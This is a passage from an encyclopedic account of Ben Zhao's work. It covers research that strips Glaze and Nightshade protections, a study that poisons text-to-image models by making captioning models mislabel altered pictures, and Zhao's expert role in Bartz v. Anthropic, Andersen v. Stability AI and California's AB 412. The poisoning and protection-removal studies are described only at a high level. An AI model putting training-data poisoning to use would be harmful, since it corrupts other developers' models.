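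Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, designed a study that met both objections. Two of the four researchers, Carlini and Tramèr, had also worked on the 2021 paper about Fawkes. The team tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, on the work of five historical and five contemporary artists, using ordinary image-processing software to weaken the cloaks. Paid online workers then compared imitations made from protected pictures with imitations made from unprotected ones. The protection had no effect if workers preferred each kind half the time, and it worked if they almost never preferred the imitation made from protected pictures.

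The most effective method gave a median above 40% for all three tools. Results were similar for historical and contemporary artists, at 42.2% and 43.5%, so the lab's second objection to IMPRESS did not apply here.

Perhaps more worryingly, even when no one tried to remove Glaze's cloak, the workers preferred the imitation made from protected pictures 30% of the time, whereas the lab's own figures imply at most 10% on the same scale. After talking to the lab, Hönig and colleagues attributed the gap mostly to small differences in the software each group used to tune the generator, and an artist can't control which software a mimic picks.

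The study was small, and its judges were not artists. Most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study that showed the tools' limits. Hönig and colleagues reply that ordinary viewers are potential customers, so artists can lose work to imitations that satisfy those viewers. This seems right for much commercial illustration, although artists might notice failures that the judges missed. Protection also varied a lot between artists and looked strongest for those whom the generator imitated badly even from unprotected pictures. The tools give artists no way to check which group they are in.

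The researchers told the lab about their results before publishing them. By then Glaze had reached version 2.0, which they found no more resistant than the version in their main study. The lab then released version 2.1, which it said was more resistant to the attack, though it did not promise immunity.

The two groups disagree most about what an update can achieve. Hönig and colleagues argue that artists always have to protect their work before a mimic copies it. A new version cannot protect pictures that a mimic has already saved, and older copies may survive in web archives even if the artist replaces them. On the Glaze website, the lab answered that the researchers had underestimated artists' resilience, and that artists understand this is "an ongoing battle" and will update their tools and treat their pictures again as needed. The reply makes sense for an artist who keeps producing new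 work in a changing style, but does not help much with a large body of old work. The lab had conceded that point in its original paper, and had also called Glaze a first step while artists wait for courts and lawmakers.

*GLEAN* (2024) describes a method for removing the protection, trained on pictures protected with version 2.1, and reports promising results. Version 2.2, a later Windows release, added support for newer graphics cards.

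*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) was the most serious challenge to Nightshade. It trained a program on examples of protected pictures to recognize and remove the protective changes. The program detected 99.98% of Nightshade images and flagged no clean ones. In the lab's own earlier tests, no filter had caught even half of the poisoned images. LightShed also worked against Glaze and other tools, and a single model could recognize several kinds of protection.

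LightShed's removal step matters more than its detection rate. In the Nightshade paper, Shan and colleagues had argued that detection would not be a defeat, because a company that filtered out poisoned images would no longer be training on them, which is what their owners wanted. That argument no longer holds if the company is willing to use LightShed to make the images usable again. The company would still have to check everything it scraped, and the expense might deter it, though probably less than a ruined model would. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the LightShed researchers, called the work a chance to "co-evolve defenses" with the makers of tools like Nightshade.

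Removing these protections also takes less skill than it used to. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can remove them, and in some tests outperformed a method built for the purpose. The paper recommends these models as the standard comparison for any new removal method. Protection tools therefore have to withstand software that many people already use for other purposes.

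### Crawlers and captions

The lab's more recent work also looks at earlier stages, when companies collect and caption pictures. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Enze Liu, Elisa Luo, Shan, Zhao and two colleagues measured how well websites can keep AI crawlers out and surveyed 203 professional artists. Artists wanted tools like robots.txt, but many did not know about them or could not set them up on the services that host their portfolios. Some crawlers also ignored robots.txt instructions. Services that block crawlers at the network level protected sites better, but they had limits too, and few sites used them.

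Companies increasingly use AI models to caption training pictures instead of relying on the text found beside them. The Nightshade paper had found that this barely helped as a defense, since the captioning model still labeled the altered photograph of a dog "dog". In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (2025), Wu, Ronik Bhaskar and colleagues attacked the captioning model directly. They made small changes to ordinary-looking pictures so that the model described them wrongly, and an image generator trained on the results learned the false pairing. The method also worked on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft. Some defenses worked until the researchers adapted the attack. They expect attackers and defenders to keep adapting, which will make training data worse and more expensive.

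## Honors, court work and public positions since 2022

Glaze made Zhao a public figure and earned him many of his honors since 2022. Lawyers for authors and artists suing AI companies hired him as a technical expert, and he began working with state legislators.

### Honors

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, named Zhao a Fellow in its 2021 class. The University of Chicago announced the honor in January 2022, more than a year before Glaze came out.

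In 2023, USENIX, an association of computing researchers and engineers, awarded Glaze the Internet Defense Prize and named the Glaze paper a distinguished paper at its security conference. Glaze also won a Chicago Innovation Award and a special mention in TIME's list of the year's best inventions. Zhao's short biographies list the Internet Defense Prize among his honors, but he shares it equally with Shan, Cryan and the rest of the team.

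In 2024 TIME named Zhao to its TIME100 AI list of the most influential people in the field. In an announcement by the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science, he shared the credit with Zheng, their students, and the artists and writers who work with the lab. He also said that "an aura of inevitability", promised benefits to society and large profits had driven the rush to generative AI. In his view, many of those benefits had yet to appear, but the technology had already led to copyright violations, deepfakes and damage to creative work.

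The same year, the Concept Art Association gave him its Community Impact Award for Glaze and Nightshade. According to an earlier biography at LightBox Expo, it is the award he is proudest of. The lab also won a distinguished paper award at an ACM security conference for a study of whether people and software can tell human art from AI images. The University of Chicago profile lists no honors for 2025 or 2026.

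### Identifying pirated books in Bartz v. Anthropic

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over pirated copies of their books. They wanted to represent everyone whose books the company had taken. Anthropic objected that identifying the books it had and their owners would be unmanageable.

Zhao was the plaintiffs' technical expert. He confirms this in *Declaration of Dr. Ben Yanbin Zhao* (2025), a sworn statement for a different case, which also lists the two declarations he had filed against Anthropic that spring.

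Anthropic had downloaded about five million files from LibGen and two million from PiLiMi, both pirate libraries, and 196,640 from a collection called Books3. LibGen and PiLiMi came with catalogs that gave each book's title, author and ISBN, along with a hash of the file. These catalogs were the plaintiffs' main evidence, but some entries were wrong. Zhao proposed a way to check them against the text itself. A hash of the whole file is not enough, because the same book saved in another format produces a different hash. His method therefore works on sentences:

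1. Take the full text of a known book, split it into sentences and drop those under ten words, since short phrases turn up in many books.
2. Hash each remaining sentence.
3. Do the same to an unknown file and compare the two sets of hashes.
4. If only some hashes match, look at where they fall. Matches spread evenly through the file suggest the same book, while a cluster suggests a different book that quotes it.
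5. Have a person check any doubtful case.

Zhao found the named plaintiffs' books in LibGen this way. The idea resembles the fingerprints that SpamWatch computed for junk mail.

In July 2025, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the method in his *Order on Class Certification*. Anthropic's expert, Mohit Iyyer, had found no fundamental flaw in it and no case where it identified a book that Anthropic did not have. Iyyer suggested improvements, such as cleaning up the text before hashing it, and questioned how close a match needed to be. Alsup left that question for the experts to argue before a jury.

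Alsup refused to certify a class for Books3. The collection had no separate catalog, and some filenames were as vague as "math". More than 1,200 files were empty, and about 3,750 had only partial content. Zhao's method needs a known book for comparison, and for many of these files nobody could easily tell which book to try. He found that the plaintiffs' expert had offered no convincing way to speed up the search.

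The two sides agreed to settle in August 2025, while Anthropic was asking an appeals court to review the class certification, so no jury tested Zhao's method. The district court gave final approval in July 2026. According to the court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), Anthropic will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, which is four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. The final list had 482,460 works, far fewer than the seven million files, partly because the class covered only books with an ISBN or Amazon number and a timely copyright registration. By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the listed works.

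### Consent and fair use

In his declaration, Zhao says his tools are meant to help creators keep their work from being used for training "without credit, compensation or consent". The Bartz case did not establish that AI companies must credit creators, compensate them or get their consent.

The $1.5 billion was for piracy. Alsup had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, a doctrine in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. In the certification order, he also declined to certify a class for books that Anthropic had bought on paper and scanned, because his earlier ruling left their owners little to recover. On that reasoning, a company can buy one copy of a novel, scan it and train a model on it without asking the author or paying more than the cover price.

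The strongest legal answer to Zhao's position is that AI training could be fair use, though this is not settled law. Adam Eisgrau of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, made this argument to California senators in June 2026 (CalMatters, *Senate Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He cited two decisions from the same federal district in support, but acknowledged that they left questions open and that more than 100 copyright cases were still pending.

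### Access to secrets in Andersen v. Stability AI

One of those cases is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, in which a group of artists is suing Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway over image generators. Karla Ortiz, who worked with the lab on Glaze, is one of the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs' lawyers wanted Zhao to examine the companies' source code and training data, and the companies objected that he could use what he learned to attack their products.

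In his May 2025 declaration, Zhao replied that Glaze and Nightshade were free, that grants and donations paid for them, and that he had no plans to commercialize them. He described their development as "for all intents and purposes, complete", apart from responses to attacks by other researchers. He argued that seeing the training data would not help him, because checking hundreds of millions of images for traces of his tools would take computing power he did not have. He also offered to avoid any documents about getting around the tools.

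Zhao said he knew of no reliable way to detect images treated with Glaze or Nightshade, but LightShed, published the same year, detected nearly all Nightshade images. He also said that both tools were meant to disrupt only later fine-tuning, not a model's initial training. But Shan and colleagues had also designed Nightshade to deter companies that train new models.

Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros sided with the companies in July 2025. In the *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao* (2025), she accepted that work on Glaze and Nightshade was essentially finished. But Zhao had not agreed to stop developing other poisoning tools during the case, which she called "a wholly legitimate choice." She was concerned that he could not keep what he had read from influencing his later research, though she did not suggest that he would deliberately misuse it. She found that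 his work put him in an "adversarial posture" toward the companies, even though he did not compete with them for customers.

The artists' lawyers argued that the tools hurt the companies only to the extent that the companies misappropriate art. Cisneros replied that she could not assume they do, because that is the central issue of the case. She also found that other experts could do the job, citing Emily Wenger, Zhao's former student, whom plaintiffs had retained in a similar case against Google.

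The artists asked District Judge William Orrick to overturn the ruling, arguing that making Zhao pause his research would violate his right to free speech. In Stability AI's *Defendants' Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Pretrial Order* (2025), the four companies accused him of a "mission to sabotage" their technology. Their best evidence was the lab's new paper on fooling captioning models, which introduced Hemlock, a tool the lab planned to release to artists. In the paper, the researchers also complained that they could not find out what data or captions Stability AI had used for one of its models. Zhao would have seen records of that kind as an expert. His assurance in May had covered only Glaze and Nightshade, so it remained accurate, but Hemlock made the judge's concern about future tools much less hypothetical.

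Orrick upheld the ruling in August. In the *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025), he acknowledged that no earlier case had dealt with an academic whose research threatened the other side's products. Zhao may still testify and advise the artists but may not see the companies' most confidential material.

Other AI companies had been less resistant. According to Zhao's declaration, Anthropic did not press any objection to his seeing its confidential material in Bartz, nor did OpenAI or Microsoft in two New York lawsuits brought by authors. Those cases are about books, and his tools work only on images.

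### State legislation

According to his current LightBox Expo biography, Zhao works with legislators in California and Illinois on AI laws, though it doesn't name any bills. It also lists him as founder and president of ETCH, a nonprofit that advocates for human creativity and ethical AI. ETCH apparently stands for Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity, although the page has "Ethnical" for "Ethical". The biography is the only source here for the Illinois work and his role at ETCH.

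His work in California is better documented. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 412, the AI Copyright Transparency Act, to let copyright owners find out whether a developer used their work to train a generative model. The bill does not forbid training or require payment. The Assembly passed it 42 to 13, according to the Transparency Coalition's *California Assembly approves AI Copyright Transparency Act, bill now moves to Senate*.

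The version that reached the Senate required developers to document the copyrighted works they used and who owned them. Business groups objected in CalChamber's letter *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan) Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which pointed out that copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work in tangible form, even without registration. That makes a complete list of works and owners very hard to compile.

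Zhao testified for the bill before the Senate's privacy committee on June 8, 2026. He had two minutes and spoke mainly about whether companies could comply. He said that software for finding identical or very similar files is well established and that the storage companies Dell, NetApp and HP all sell it. He gave the senators a handout with a working implementation.

Eisgrau disagreed. A digital fingerprint has to identify one work and still recognize altered copies of it. He argued that these goals conflict, so any system will produce false matches and miss real ones. He added that no single method works for all of text, pictures, sound and video, and that finding the current owner is often difficult even when the work is known.

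The Bartz record mostly supports Zhao on books. Anthropic itself used hashing and catalog data to identify books and remove duplicates, and its expert found no false matches in Zhao's method. The record is weaker evidence for pictures and music, because storage systems mainly detect exact copies and a cropped or recolored picture is harder to match.

At the hearing, Bauer-Kahan also accepted amendments that removed the duty to document every work. Instead, an owner would ask a developer about her own work. This avoids much of the problem that defeated the Books3 class, because the owner already knows which work to look for. It also answers part of the objection from Chudi Iregbulem, who runs a three-person music app and testified that he would have to document every song his users had ever played.

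The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposed the bill for other reasons. In 2025 it argued that the bill would burden small companies and noncommercial developers with paperwork and lawsuits, and so strengthen large companies. In a letter for the group, Alajaji (2026) wrote that the many pending lawsuits show copyright owners are not powerless. Bartz partly supports this, since the authors won a large settlement, but they had to sue and rely partly on Anthropic's internal records to establish which books it had taken.

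The privacy committee passed the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee heard it on June 23. *Standing Strong* (themuse, 2026), a supporter's account of the hearing, reports that Eisgrau argued against the bill by listing Zhao's own tools, Nightshade and Glaze, among the new tools that made it "increasingly unnecessary".

Zhao had addressed this two weeks earlier. He gave the privacy committee the figure of 13 million downloads that appears in his biography. That number does not show how many artists use the tools, and his declaration says the project does not track users. He also told the senators that the tools protect only visual artists against very specific kinds of misuse, and that companies and researchers constantly attack the tools. They do nothing for writers, musicians, voice actors or video makers. An artist also cannot use either tool to find out whether a company has already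 trained on her work, which AB 412 would let her ask.
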